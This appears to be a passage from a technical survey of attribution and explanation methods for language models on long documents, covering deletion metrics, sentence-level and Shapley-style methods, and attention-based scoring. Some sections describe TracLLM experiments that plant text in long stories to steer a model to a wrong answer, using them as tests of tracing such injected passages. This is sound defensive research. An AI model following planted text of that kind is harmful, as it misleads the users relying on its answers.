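Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, keep removing pieces until none are left, whereas the tests of Focus-LIME stopped after 100 words.

RISE measures how much of the target remains. The tester rescales the target to a number r, which is 1 for the full text and 0 when masks cover every eligible token, and calculates the area under the curve of r. With the 20 steps of 5% that Pan and colleagues use and the trapezoidal rule that Yuan and colleagues apply to the area, the formula is

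RISE = (1/20) · Σ (rₖ₋₁ + rₖ)/2, for k = 1 to 20.

MAS also takes the size of the attribution scores into account. If aₖ is the share of the total attribution that lies on tokens still visible at step k, MAS uses the same formula with rₖ replaced by

rₖ + |rₖ − aₖ|, up to a maximum of 1.

An explanation therefore does well if the tokens with half of the credit also cause half of the fall. Liang and colleagues use the remaining share in the formula, but Pan and colleagues print it with the share already removed. This is probably a misprint, because the printed version would give the largest possible penalty at every step to an explanation that correctly gave all the credit to one decisive token.

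Evidence recovery needs no further runs of the model. If E is the set of known evidence tokens and T the top-scored 10% of input tokens, then

recovery = (number of tokens in both T and E) / (number of tokens in E).

### What happens to them as the text grows

Suppose a contract of 6,000 words mentions Illinois law in 12 places, and a single mention is enough for the model to answer yes with certainty. A perfect explanation ranks the 12 mentions first. Deleting the top ten words leaves two mentions, so the answer doesn't change and AOPC over ten words is 0. Over 100 words it is 0.89, because the answer changes at the twelfth deletion. Over all 6,000 words it is 0.998, but a much worse explanation that ranked the last mention 600th would still score 0.90.

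Edin and colleagues show the same effect with a model that has four inputs. It adds 0.7 to its output if either of the first two inputs is on, and 0.3 if either of the other two is on. Deleting the inputs one at a time in the best possible order lowers the output by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and then 1, so no explanation can get an AOPC above 0.6. If both inputs in a pair must be on to add that pair's amount, the highest possible AOPC is 0.925. On one dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one real model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

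To fix this, they rescale AOPC so that 0 is the worst score any order of deletion could get and 1 is the best. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order, which they did for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used a beam search, in which the number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length. Their longest texts were film reviews with a median of 132 words. For a 20,000-token contract and the 8-billion-parameter model, a beam search of width five would take about two billion runs, or more than a century of GPU time.

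Percentage-based scores have a different problem, because 5% or 10% of a long document is a lot of text. The table uses the LRP example in which each of 20 evidence tokens has 111 times the attribution of a background token. It assumes that the answer depends only on those 20 tokens and disappears once they are all masked.

| | 512 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
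| lowest rank of the evidence that still gives this RISE | 25 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| lowest rank that still gives 100% recovery | 51 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| MAS | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

RISE and recovery scores stay perfect even if 49,980 irrelevant tokens rank above the evidence. The MAS score worsens as the text grows, even when the ranking stays the same, because the background tokens together receive a larger share of the attribution. A method that gives every token a tiny score therefore does worse on MAS for longer texts than one that sets those scores to zero.

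A RISE of 0.025 is also the lowest value that 20 steps allow under the trapezoidal rule. FlashTrace scored exactly 0.025 on inputs of 4,096 tokens, which Pan and colleagues took as a sign of reliability on longer texts. If their program used this rule, no method could have scored lower, so the test couldn't have detected a better one. Testing a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 at every text length, would be closer to what a reader can use.

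### Removing the evidence or keeping it

Many papers report two versions of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness measures how far the target falls when the tester removes the highest-scored pieces, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when the tester keeps only those pieces, so lower is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can contradict each other, especially when a text repeats itself. Suppose a contract mentions "Illinois" twice and "Chicago" once. "Illinois" adds 0.6 to the probability of yes whether it appears once or twice, and "Chicago" adds 0.4. One explanation highlights a single "Illinois" and another highlights "Chicago". The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted word, which leaves a probability of 0.6 for "Illinois" and 0.4 for "Chicago", so the first explanation scores better. The comprehensiveness test deletes the highlighted word instead.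 Deleting one "Illinois" changes nothing because the other remains, while deleting "Chicago" lowers the probability by 0.4, so the second explanation scores better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity measures the squared error between the change an explanation predicts and the model's actual change. They argue that faithfulness is not fully specified, and that testers fill in the rest by choosing which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in an explanation's favour and how to combine the results. On this view, whether a test is right depends on its use. Someone who wants to redact every trace of a fact needs comprehensiveness, while a reader who wants one passage that justifies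 the answer needs sufficiency.

Faithfulness scores can also rise without explanations agreeing more with people's. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, explained four versions of the model DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters. On common-sense questions, comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score, rose from 0.30 for the smallest model to 0.39 for the largest, but the overlap between LIME's explanations and the words people had highlighted stayed at 0.23. The rise doesn't prove that LIME explains larger models better, since the highest possible score may have risen too.

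Heyen and colleagues also found low comprehensiveness for sentence pairs whose correct label was "neutral", meaning that neither sentence confirms or contradicts the other. They suggest that a neutral pair usually stays neutral when words are deleted. Similarly, if a model answered that a contract has no termination clause, deleting words would not change the answer, so even a good explanation would score near zero.

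### Text unlike anything the model has seen

Deleting more text gets past the repeated evidence, but it produces inputs unlike any the model met in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the size of the change in the model's output then depends on chance. If a model learns to classify single words and never sees the mask token, its output for that token depends largely on its random initial weights. An explanation that compares a word with the mask then partly describes those weights, while readers assume that it describes what the model learned. The paper considers the usual objection too weak. That objection is that nobody can tell whether the answer changed because information was missing or because the text was strange, but for any one trained model, the removal did cause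 the change.

A deletion score depends partly on how the tokens are removed. One study tested five ways of removing tokens from short texts, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The models kept the most accuracy when the removed tokens were replaced with mask tokens or when attention to them was blocked. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens, and cutting the tokens out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 5 points more than blocking attention.

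Hase and colleagues then trained models on ordinary texts and on copies with most of their tokens removed. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. But the explanations scored lower. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52 points for the ordinary models and 36 for the retrained ones. The ordinary models' confidence had apparently been easier to lower because texts with missing tokens were unfamiliar to them.

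They also made it easier to keep confidence high. Random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On one dataset, the ordinary models were on average 17 points more confident about the chosen fragments than about the full text. Those fragments were probably not all good explanations.

The texts in these experiments were short, with average lengths of about 11 to 484 words and a limit of 512 tokens, according to the paper's supplement. Retraining also doesn't help explain a commercial language model, and it would produce a different model from the one in use. Blocking attention to the removed tokens is more practical for long documents on open models, because it keeps every remaining token in its original position.

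### Documents with known evidence

Poerner and colleagues avoided leaving gaps in the text. They shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and used a classifier to predict each document's topic. If the classifier predicted "electronics", an explanation counted as a hit when its highest-scored word came from a post about electronics. This test needs no human annotation and keeps the sentences grammatical.

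In a second test, a model predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation scored a hit if it ranked the verb's subject first. The table includes LIMSSE, the paper's version of LIME, which runs the model on snippets of up to six consecutive words. The ranges cover the different networks tested.

| | topic of a hybrid document | subject of a verb |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 79–89% | 86–91% |
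| DeepLIFT | 78–89% | 85–91% |
| LIMSSE | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| random word | 19–22% | 27% |

LIMSSE was slightly ahead on topics, but on verbs it did no better than a rule that always picks the last word before the verb. Its snippets are too short to connect a verb to a distant subject. This weakness would not have shown up in a test that can be solved with local clues alone.

These were small recurrent and convolutional networks, so the high scores for LRP and DeepLIFT are weak evidence of how well the methods work on current language models. The known answers are also imperfect, because a positive restaurant review contains neutral sentences and sometimes negative ones. Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously. The hybrid test would be easy to extend to thousands of sentences, although it checks only one word per document.

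For long inputs, researchers now mostly borrow tasks from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to test the models themselves. The magic-number and variable-tracking tasks in the tests of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace come from it. In the magic-number tasks, a typical planted sentence is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". In the variable-tracking tasks, the model has to find every variable with a given value, and other chains of assignments can serve as distractors. *RULER* used inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, far longer than the 1,024 in the recovery tests of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace.

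Planted evidence is easier to find than evidence in a real document because it usually occurs once and stands out from the surrounding text, as it does in the test of MambaLRP. The tasks also deliberately limit how much a model can use background knowledge, which it relies on constantly when reading a contract. Hsieh and colleagues write that finding a single planted sentence shows only a superficial understanding of long texts. Explaining how a model found that sentence is a similarly limited test of an explanation method.

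The test also counts the whole planted sentence as known evidence, but the model may need only "long-context" and "12345". A faithful explanation would then give "One of the special" almost no credit, and the test would mark it down for that. Only an experiment that deletes those words separately could show whether the model used them.

### Why AttnLRP scored 21% and 83%

The conflicting results for AttnLRP come from the variable-tracking task with two steps and three parallel chains. The table also includes other methods and the RISE scores for this task. Both teams used Qwen3-8B, the same 100 puzzles and a budget of 10%.

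| | recovery, Pan | recovery, Liang | RISE, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Information Flow Routes | 14% | 81% | 0.16 |
| masking one sentence at a time | 6% | 27% | 0.38 |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |

A faulty implementation of AttnLRP is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two papers report the same RISE and MAS scores for it and the same recovery on the six tasks with planted magic numbers. Recovery on variable tracking also rose sharply for other methods.

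The clearest difference is that only Pan and colleagues let the question and instructions take up places in the budget. Suppose the evidence is 30 tokens long, so that 21% is about 6 tokens and 83% is about 25. The budget for the full input is 102 tokens. To push out the other 19 evidence tokens, the question and instructions would have to fill between about 20 and 96 of those places, depending on how high the evidence ranked within the passage, so a few dozen tokens of instructions could be enough.

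On the four-step puzzles, FlashTrace's recovery fell from 76% to 68% in the later paper. Leaving out the question can't move evidence down the ranking, so this fall must have another cause. Two possible causes are that Liang and colleagues ran FlashTrace with three tracing steps instead of one, and that 10% of the passage is fewer tokens than 10% of the whole input.

The choice of which output to explain probably doesn't account for the jump in AttnLRP's recovery, since both papers describe explaining the answer without the reasoning before it. But it does make the RISE column harder to interpret. The deletion test measures the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so AttnLRP's score depends partly on text it wasn't used to explain. This mismatch doesn't fully account for the score, because Pan and colleagues also used Information Flow Routes to explain only the answer,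 and its RISE score is half of AttnLRP's.

Calculating recovery twice from one saved set of AttnLRP scores, with and without the question, would show how much the ranking matters. Until someone does, 83% is the more useful figure for a reader who already knows the question and wants to find the evidence in the document. The 21% applies to a display that highlights the whole prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares attributions between models, also got different results depending on which text it included. Its measure of how well the change caused by a deletion in one model predicts the size of the attribution in another rose from 0.108 to 0.425 when the analysis left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text.

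### What a published score has to include

Anyone who publishes a recovery score should give the input length, the exact output explained, the tokens that could be ranked, the budget in tokens, whether negative scores count, and the score a random ranking would achieve. For a deletion test, readers need to know what replaced the removed tokens, how many were removed at each step, and whether the target was a probability or a log-probability. If the tester rescaled the curve, readers also need the unscaled values at both ends, because rescaling can produce a dramatic curve even when the document barely affects the answer.

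The best possible score is worth reporting wherever it is practical to compute. For long documents, a substitute that takes less computation is to compare against random tokens from the same passage, as suggested earlier for Focus-LIME.

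## Scoring sentences and passages instead of words

Many of the failures described so far come from scoring every word or token. A contract of 15,000 words has only about 1,000 sentences, or 150 passages of 100 words. LIME's regression can't reliably score the contract's 1,200 distinct words from 1,000 altered copies, but it can score 150 passages with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points if the scatter is 10 points. Deleting each passage in turn takes 150 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, or about five minutes, whereas deleting each token in turn takes almost 12 hours.

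Deleting a larger unit also has a larger effect. When a model answers yes only if five particular words are all present, LIME gives each word about 6 points. If the five words are in the same sentence, deleting that sentence removes them all, and LIME gives the sentence the full 100 points.

Removing whole sentences instead of words makes the altered copies look more like real documents. A contract with half its sentences missing is odd, but the remaining sentences are still grammatical. The explanation is also easier to read. Ten highlighted sentences from a 50-page contract fill about half a page and make sense by themselves, unlike ten highlighted words.

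### ContextCite: LIME on sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's procedure to sentences. It makes copies of the text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and runs each copy through the model to get the probability of the original answer. It then fits one weight per sentence using LASSO, the sparse regression that LIME's library no longer uses by default. All copies count equally, so the weights describe the model's behaviour across all versions of the text, including those far from the original.

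The regression's target is the logit of the probability,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A linear formula fits probabilities badly near 0 and 1 because they can't go past those limits, whereas the logit has no limits. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, a drop of about one percentage point, the logit falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Using the logit therefore makes evidence easier to detect when the model is very confident.

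In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 copies of the text. LASSO can work with fewer copies than sentences because most weights are zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and deleting both lowered the logit by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this condition, even in long articles. The researchers also tested the regression on copies it hadn't been fitted to, and found that LASSO needed fewer copies than ordinary least squares to predict accurately. With 32 copies, however, the typical error in each weight is over a third of the scatter, even if LASSO picks the right two sentences. With 256 copies, it is about an eighth.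 Thirty-two copies are enough to find sentences with large effects, but not to rank those with small ones.

In tests on news articles, Wikipedia articles and questions that draw on several documents, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity in meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. The Wikipedia articles were the longest, averaging 166 sentences, and every text had to fit into 8,192 tokens. For the 20,000-token contract, 32 copies would take about 30 seconds and 256 would take four minutes. If only a few sentences matter, 256 may well be enough, because in theory the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sentences.

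ContextCite can also score single words, but its word scores were worse than its sentence scores at predicting the effect of random deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and because words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do. The comparison isn't exact, since the word test used a different dataset, but both explanations are consistent with LIME's problems on words.

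Sentences can also depend on one another. In the text "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. A linear formula also fits badly when many sentences state the same fact. Users can check the fit by leaving a few copies of the text out of the regression and comparing the formula's predictions for them with the model's results.

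The same set of copies can explain every statement in a response, so a long answer adds little computing time. But ContextCite explains each statement given the ones before it. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the second statement, because the first already supplies the birth year.

### Passages that repeat or complete each other

Two simpler methods score passages without a regression. Leave-one-out deletes one passage and measures how far the answer's probability falls. The opposite approach gives the model only one passage and measures the answer's probability. Each method fails in a different situation, and Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are designed to avoid both failures.

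To calculate Shapley values, a program starts with no passages, adds them one by one in some order, and records how much each raises the target. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(earlier passages and i) − v(earlier passages)],

where v is the probability of the original answer with those passages as the text. The table shows the scores when an answer depends on two passages and its probability is always either 0 or 1.

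| | both passages needed | either passage enough |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 1 each | 0 each |
| each passage alone | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Shapley values also shrink more slowly than regression weights when evidence repeats. If any one of ten passages is enough to produce the answer, each has a Shapley value of 10 percentage points. A regression fitted to copies of the text with about half the passages deleted gives each passage a weight of 0.2 points.

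There are too many possible orders for adding 200 passages to try them all, so programs sample some at random. Each order takes 200 runs, one for each passage added, so 20 orders take 4,000 runs. Using fewer orders saves time but can miss evidence. When any one of ten passages is enough for the prediction, only the first of them to appear in each order gets credit. Each of the ten has a 12% chance of never coming first in 20 orders and so getting an estimated value of zero.

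### TracLLM: from large groups to single passages

TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages before individual ones. Suppose a user wants the five most important of 200 passages. TracLLM repeatedly halves the text until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25 passages. It estimates the groups' Shapley values from 20 random orders, using 8 × 20 = 160 runs. It then keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half.

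The ten new groups have 12 or 13 passages each, and scoring them takes 200 runs. Four more rounds bring the groups down to single passages. The search takes 160 + 5 × 200 = 1,160 runs in all, compared with 4,000 for plain Shapley sampling. The runs also get shorter because discarded passages no longer appear in the text, so plain sampling processes about nine times as much text in total.

TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes little when it is added before the rest of the chain. It also repeats the search using leave-one-out and using each group alone, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

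The main test used Llama 3.1 8B and stories averaging 18,409 words, divided into 100-word passages. The researchers planted the same short text at five random places in each story to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Each method then had to select the five passages most responsible for that answer. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method selected.

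| method | precision | recall | seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 copies | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |
| each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5.4 |

Leave-one-out does badly because four planted copies remain whenever it deletes one. Repetition also explains the Shapley results. Only the first planted copy to appear in each order gets credit, and a given copy has a 33% chance of never coming first in five orders, so the expected precision is about 0.67, close to the measured 0.71. With 20 orders, the chance falls to 1%.

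Scoring each passage alone is almost as accurate as TracLLM and about 120 times as fast, because its runs together process the story only once. But the test favors this approach, since each planted copy can produce the wrong answer by itself. TracLLM also includes these scores among the three it compares, so TracLLM's high precision here is weak evidence for the Shapley part of the method. TracLLM did better with a single planted copy, which is closer to a clause that appears once in a contract. Its recall averaged 93% over three datasets, compared with 84% for scoring each passage alone.

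The advantage becomes much larger when two passages have to combine. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, one planted text supplied a phrase and another made the model use it as the answer. Scoring each passage alone had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 14%, while TracLLM had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 95%. Precision couldn't rise much above 0.4 because the methods named five passages for two planted texts. Neither text produces the answer without the other, so each one alone looks no more important than an irrelevant passage. The same would happen with the two statements needed to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie.

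Planted text that tries to control the answer is easier to trace than ordinary evidence. Wang and colleagues also planted harmless facts and asked the model about them. Deleting the five passages TracLLM identified lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to zero. In a more ordinary test, Llama 3.1 8B answered search questions from 50 retrieved texts, and a second model judged that TracLLM's top-ranked text supported the answer in 77% of cases. The other 23% aren't necessarily errors, because a model can rely on a text that doesn't support its answer.

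### When the search discards the wrong group

TracLLM can't recover a passage once it has discarded the group that contains it. Wang and colleagues prove that it won't discard any evidence if it uses exact Shapley values and the user asks for at least as many passages as there are pieces of evidence. The proof applies when the model needs all the evidence to give the answer and when any one piece is enough. If there are more pieces of evidence than requested passages, TracLLM can delete the passages it has found and search again until the answer changes. With ten planted copies and five passages per search, this took 2.11 searches on average.

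The proof doesn't cover evidence that points in opposite directions. Suppose one passage in a group of 25 raises the probability of "Illinois" by 30 points and another lowers it by 30. Adding the whole group changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero and the search may discard both passages. Smaller starting groups would reduce this risk but take more runs.

Very long documents also still take a long time to process. The earlier formula for computing time gives about nine minutes for TracLLM's Shapley searches on the stories, close to the measured total of 645 seconds (just under 11 minutes). For a million tokens, the same formula gives about 43 hours of GPU time, most of it in the first round, when the groups still cover the whole document. Scoring each passage alone would take less than two minutes.

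### AttriBoT: the same idea with smaller models

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make leave-one-out practical for large models. One is to calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model receives the large model's answer instead of writing its own, and a sentence's score is how much less probable that answer becomes when the sentence is removed.

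On HotpotQA questions, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A more cautious version uses the small model only to choose sentences, which the large model then scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores.

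AttriBoT also uses a hierarchy. It first deletes each paragraph in turn to find those with the largest effects, then deletes single sentences from a text containing only those paragraphs. If the contract has 100 paragraphs of ten sentences each and the program keeps ten paragraphs, the two rounds take under four minutes on the 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting each of the 1,000 sentences in turn from the full contract would take 35 minutes.

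Liu and colleagues measured a smaller speedup from caching, only 1.6 times. With all the shortcuts combined, AttriBoT was over 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out, and explaining an answer took a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write it. At about that speed, its agreement with the sentences people had marked as evidence fell by only 10% on one measure.

The hierarchy relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97, but it could be much lower in a contract. If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, deleting the paragraph removes both statements, but deleting only one of the sentences doesn't change the prediction. The search then finds the right paragraph but scores both sentences zero.

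Even a whole paragraph may score zero if another paragraph repeats the same fact. AttriBoT's main tests can't reveal this problem because they measure how well it reproduces ordinary leave-one-out scores, which have the same flaw. The tests also put ContextCite at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to reproduce those scores.

### MExGen: from paragraphs down to phrases

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which keeps the whole text, whereas TracLLM and AttriBoT shorten it as they search. MExGen scores large units such as paragraphs, splits the most important ones into sentences, phrases or words, and scores the text again with the remaining large units left whole. The final explanation might have phrase scores for two sentences and a single score for each of the others. Because the rest of the document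 stays in place, the copies remain close to the original, but each run takes almost as long as a run on the full text.

C-LIME, a version of MExGen, changes LIME's sampling. Instead of a fixed 5,000 copies of the text, it makes five or ten per unit, which is 500 or 1,000 for 100 paragraphs, and it removes only a few units from each copy. Removing so little makes individual effects harder to separate from noise, as it does with words, but whole paragraphs have larger effects. In a comparison on news articles with the same units and number of runs, C-LIME did clearly better than LIME, so the improvement came from the sampling and not just from the larger units.

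Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for spans of tokens. They deleted up to 20% of the tokens, highest-scored first, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Higher is better, but values aren't comparable between rows.

| model and task | C-LIME | leave-one-out in MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, summaries (XSUM) | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
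| Llama 3 8B, summaries (XSUM) | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen was ahead in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out came close to C-LIME, which suggests that repetition wasn't a serious problem in these texts. But the texts were news articles and single paragraphs, so the results don't show how well MExGen would work on a 50-page contract.

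MExGen can also explain closed models that return only text, by using the similarity between each new response and the original as the target. The choice of target affects the rankings. For summaries by DistilBART, rankings based on probabilities had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on similarity. In a survey of 88 people who work with language models, 57% thought one of the similarity measures explained the model better, and 35% preferred the probabilities. The survey measured which explanations people find plausible, not which are more faithful.

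### Scoring combinations

Even perfect passage scores don't show how the passages interact. In the earlier table, two passages each had a Shapley value of ½, whether the answer needed both or either one was enough. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* also score combinations of passages, which distinguishes the two cases.

Let s be +1 if a copy keeps a passage and −1 if it doesn't. If the answer needs both passages, its probability is

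f = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂.

If either passage is enough, it is

f = ¾ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂.

The terms for the single passages are identical. Only the constant and the last term, which belongs to the pair, differ. The last term is positive when the passages complete each other and negative when they repeat each other.

Any function of n passages can be written in this form, but the full formula has 2ⁿ terms. With 1,000 passages, it has almost 500,000 terms for pairs and 166 million for triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search possible by assuming that only a few terms are large and that each involves few passages, usually fewer than five.

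SPEX uses a search method from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. It selects the altered copies so that the terms fall into separate sums, ideally with at most one large term in each. Additional copies reverse a term's sign depending on which passages belong to it. The pattern of signs identifies those passages, so the program doesn't have to check every possible combination.

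With the published settings, the number of copies is about

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n,

or 38,000 for 1,000 features. On the contract's 1,000 sentences, that would take about ten hours of GPU time. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly altered texts up to 20% better than methods that score features separately. In one example with 128 sentences, its highest-scored triple consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

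Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of copies by also assuming that if a combination of three passages matters, its pairs and single passages usually matter too. To test this on film reviews and image captions, they took the combinations with the largest terms and looked at the smaller combinations made by removing one feature. Over 80% of these also had large terms. ProxySPEX fits a series of small decision trees to the model's outputs, because such trees are good at building large combinations from smaller ones, and then converts the trees into the formula above.

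ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on texts of at most 512 words or 128 sentences, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of words or sentences. By the same rule, a contract of 1,000 sentences would need 20,000 to 80,000 runs, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to a text that long.

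A practical compromise would be to narrow the contract to 100 sentences with a coarse search and then look for combinations among them. The second step would take roughly two to seven minutes, but the first might discard one sentence of an important pair.

Some combinations also break ProxySPEX's assumption. Suppose two amendments each switch a contract's governing law between Illinois and New York. The answer is Illinois with both amendments or neither, and New York with only one. Averaged over all copies, neither amendment has any effect by itself, so the trees have no individual effects to lead them to the pair. SPEX could still find the pair, but it fails if many combinations matter. Both papers also acknowledge that long lists of combinations are hard for people to interpret.

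### Choosing the unit

A passage score doesn't show which words mattered. If a 100-word passage about governing law has a high score, the model may have relied on "Illinois", on a "not" that excludes another state, or on both. MExGen can go on to score phrases or words, and Focus-LIME scores the individual words in a selected region. A user who only wants to find the relevant clause may not need this extra step.

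Fixed-length passages can also cut evidence in two. A 20-word sentence placed at random has a 19% chance of crossing the boundary between two 100-word passages. One passage might then end with "This agreement is governed by the laws of" and the next begin with "Illinois". A method that scores each passage alone could miss both halves, and one that deletes passages may divide the credit between them. Judging from the precision and recall figures in the test on stories, the five planted texts touched nearly six passages on average, so a list of five passages would have been incomplete even if all five were correct.

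Breaking the text at the ends of sentences or paragraphs avoids most such cuts. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM with 100-word passages, sentences and paragraphs on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Deleting the five units that TracLLM selected reduced the share of answers that followed the planted text from 77% to 4% with passages, and to 1% with either sentences or paragraphs. The sentences gave a more precise explanation than the paragraphs, because five sentences usually contain far less text than five paragraphs. Deletion is a fairer measure here than precision and recall, which aren't comparable because the choice of unit changes how many units contain planted text.

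## Attention, citations and learned features as explanations of whole documents

Most passage methods run the model on dozens or thousands of altered copies of a document. A program can instead read the model's attention weights, ask the model to cite its sources, or translate its internal activations into named concepts. All of these take much less computation, but none directly measures how the answer would change without a passage.

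### Turning attention into passage scores

The simplest way to score a passage is to average the attention weights between all tokens of the answer and all tokens of the passage, across all heads and layers. This requires the document, the question and the finished answer, and one run scores every passage.

Memory isn't the obstacle it is for LRP, because the program needs only the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the document. For a 100-token answer about the 20,000-token contract, these take about 4 GB on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 819 GB for the full attention maps. If a fused kernel has discarded the weights, the program can recompute them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that recomputing the weights and scoring the text took less than half as long as an ordinary run.

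A token can have a high attention weight and still have little influence. The weight sets how much of the token's value a head takes in, but the value itself may be close to zero. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.9 and "Illinois" a weight of 0.1, and their values are 0.1 and 10. The full stop then contributes 0.09 to the head's output and "Illinois" contributes 1. FlashTrace accounts for this by multiplying each weight by the token's value vector. Later layers may also make little use of the head's output.

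Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights agreed poorly with gradients and could often be changed without changing the output much.

Averaging over all heads adds another problem, because heads do different jobs. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model reads a football report and gives the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrates on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the kicker's three goals, while two others attend to unrelated parts of the report. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

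score of a passage = Σ θₕ · (attention from the answer to the passage in head h).

To learn the coefficients, AT2 makes 32 copies of each of 2,000 training texts, deletes random parts of each copy, and finds the coefficients that best predict how the answer's probability changes. This takes 64,000 runs, as many as 250 ContextCite explanations with 256 copies each. Each new explanation then needs less than half a run. AT2 did about as well as regressions fitted separately to each text, and coefficients learned from general questions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 makes sense for a company with thousands of contracts, but the training is hardly worthwhile for a single contract.

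### Attention on long and repetitive texts

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write in *AttnTrace* that average attention does badly on long inputs partly because most of the attention within a passage falls on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights of the others are mostly noise. They suspect that the model gathers information about a sentence at these tokens, so a high weight on a full stop may be a useful sign that the sentence before it matters. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

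The other reason is that a head's weights add up to 1, so repeated passages that support the same answer have to share that total. If a head scores twelve mentions of "Illinois" equally, none of them can get a weight above 1/12, or 8%. AttnTrace makes 30 copies of the text, each with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. A typical copy keeps about five of the twelve mentions, so each of those can get about 20%.

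AttnTrace therefore perturbs the text, although it measures attention in the copies instead of comparing probabilities. Processing the 30 copies of the contract takes about 22 seconds by the earlier formula. Its published scoring formula also adds avoidable noise, because it divides a passage's total by 30 instead of by the number of copies that contain the passage. That number is 12 on average but typically differs from that by almost 3, so chance alone changes a score by about a fifth.

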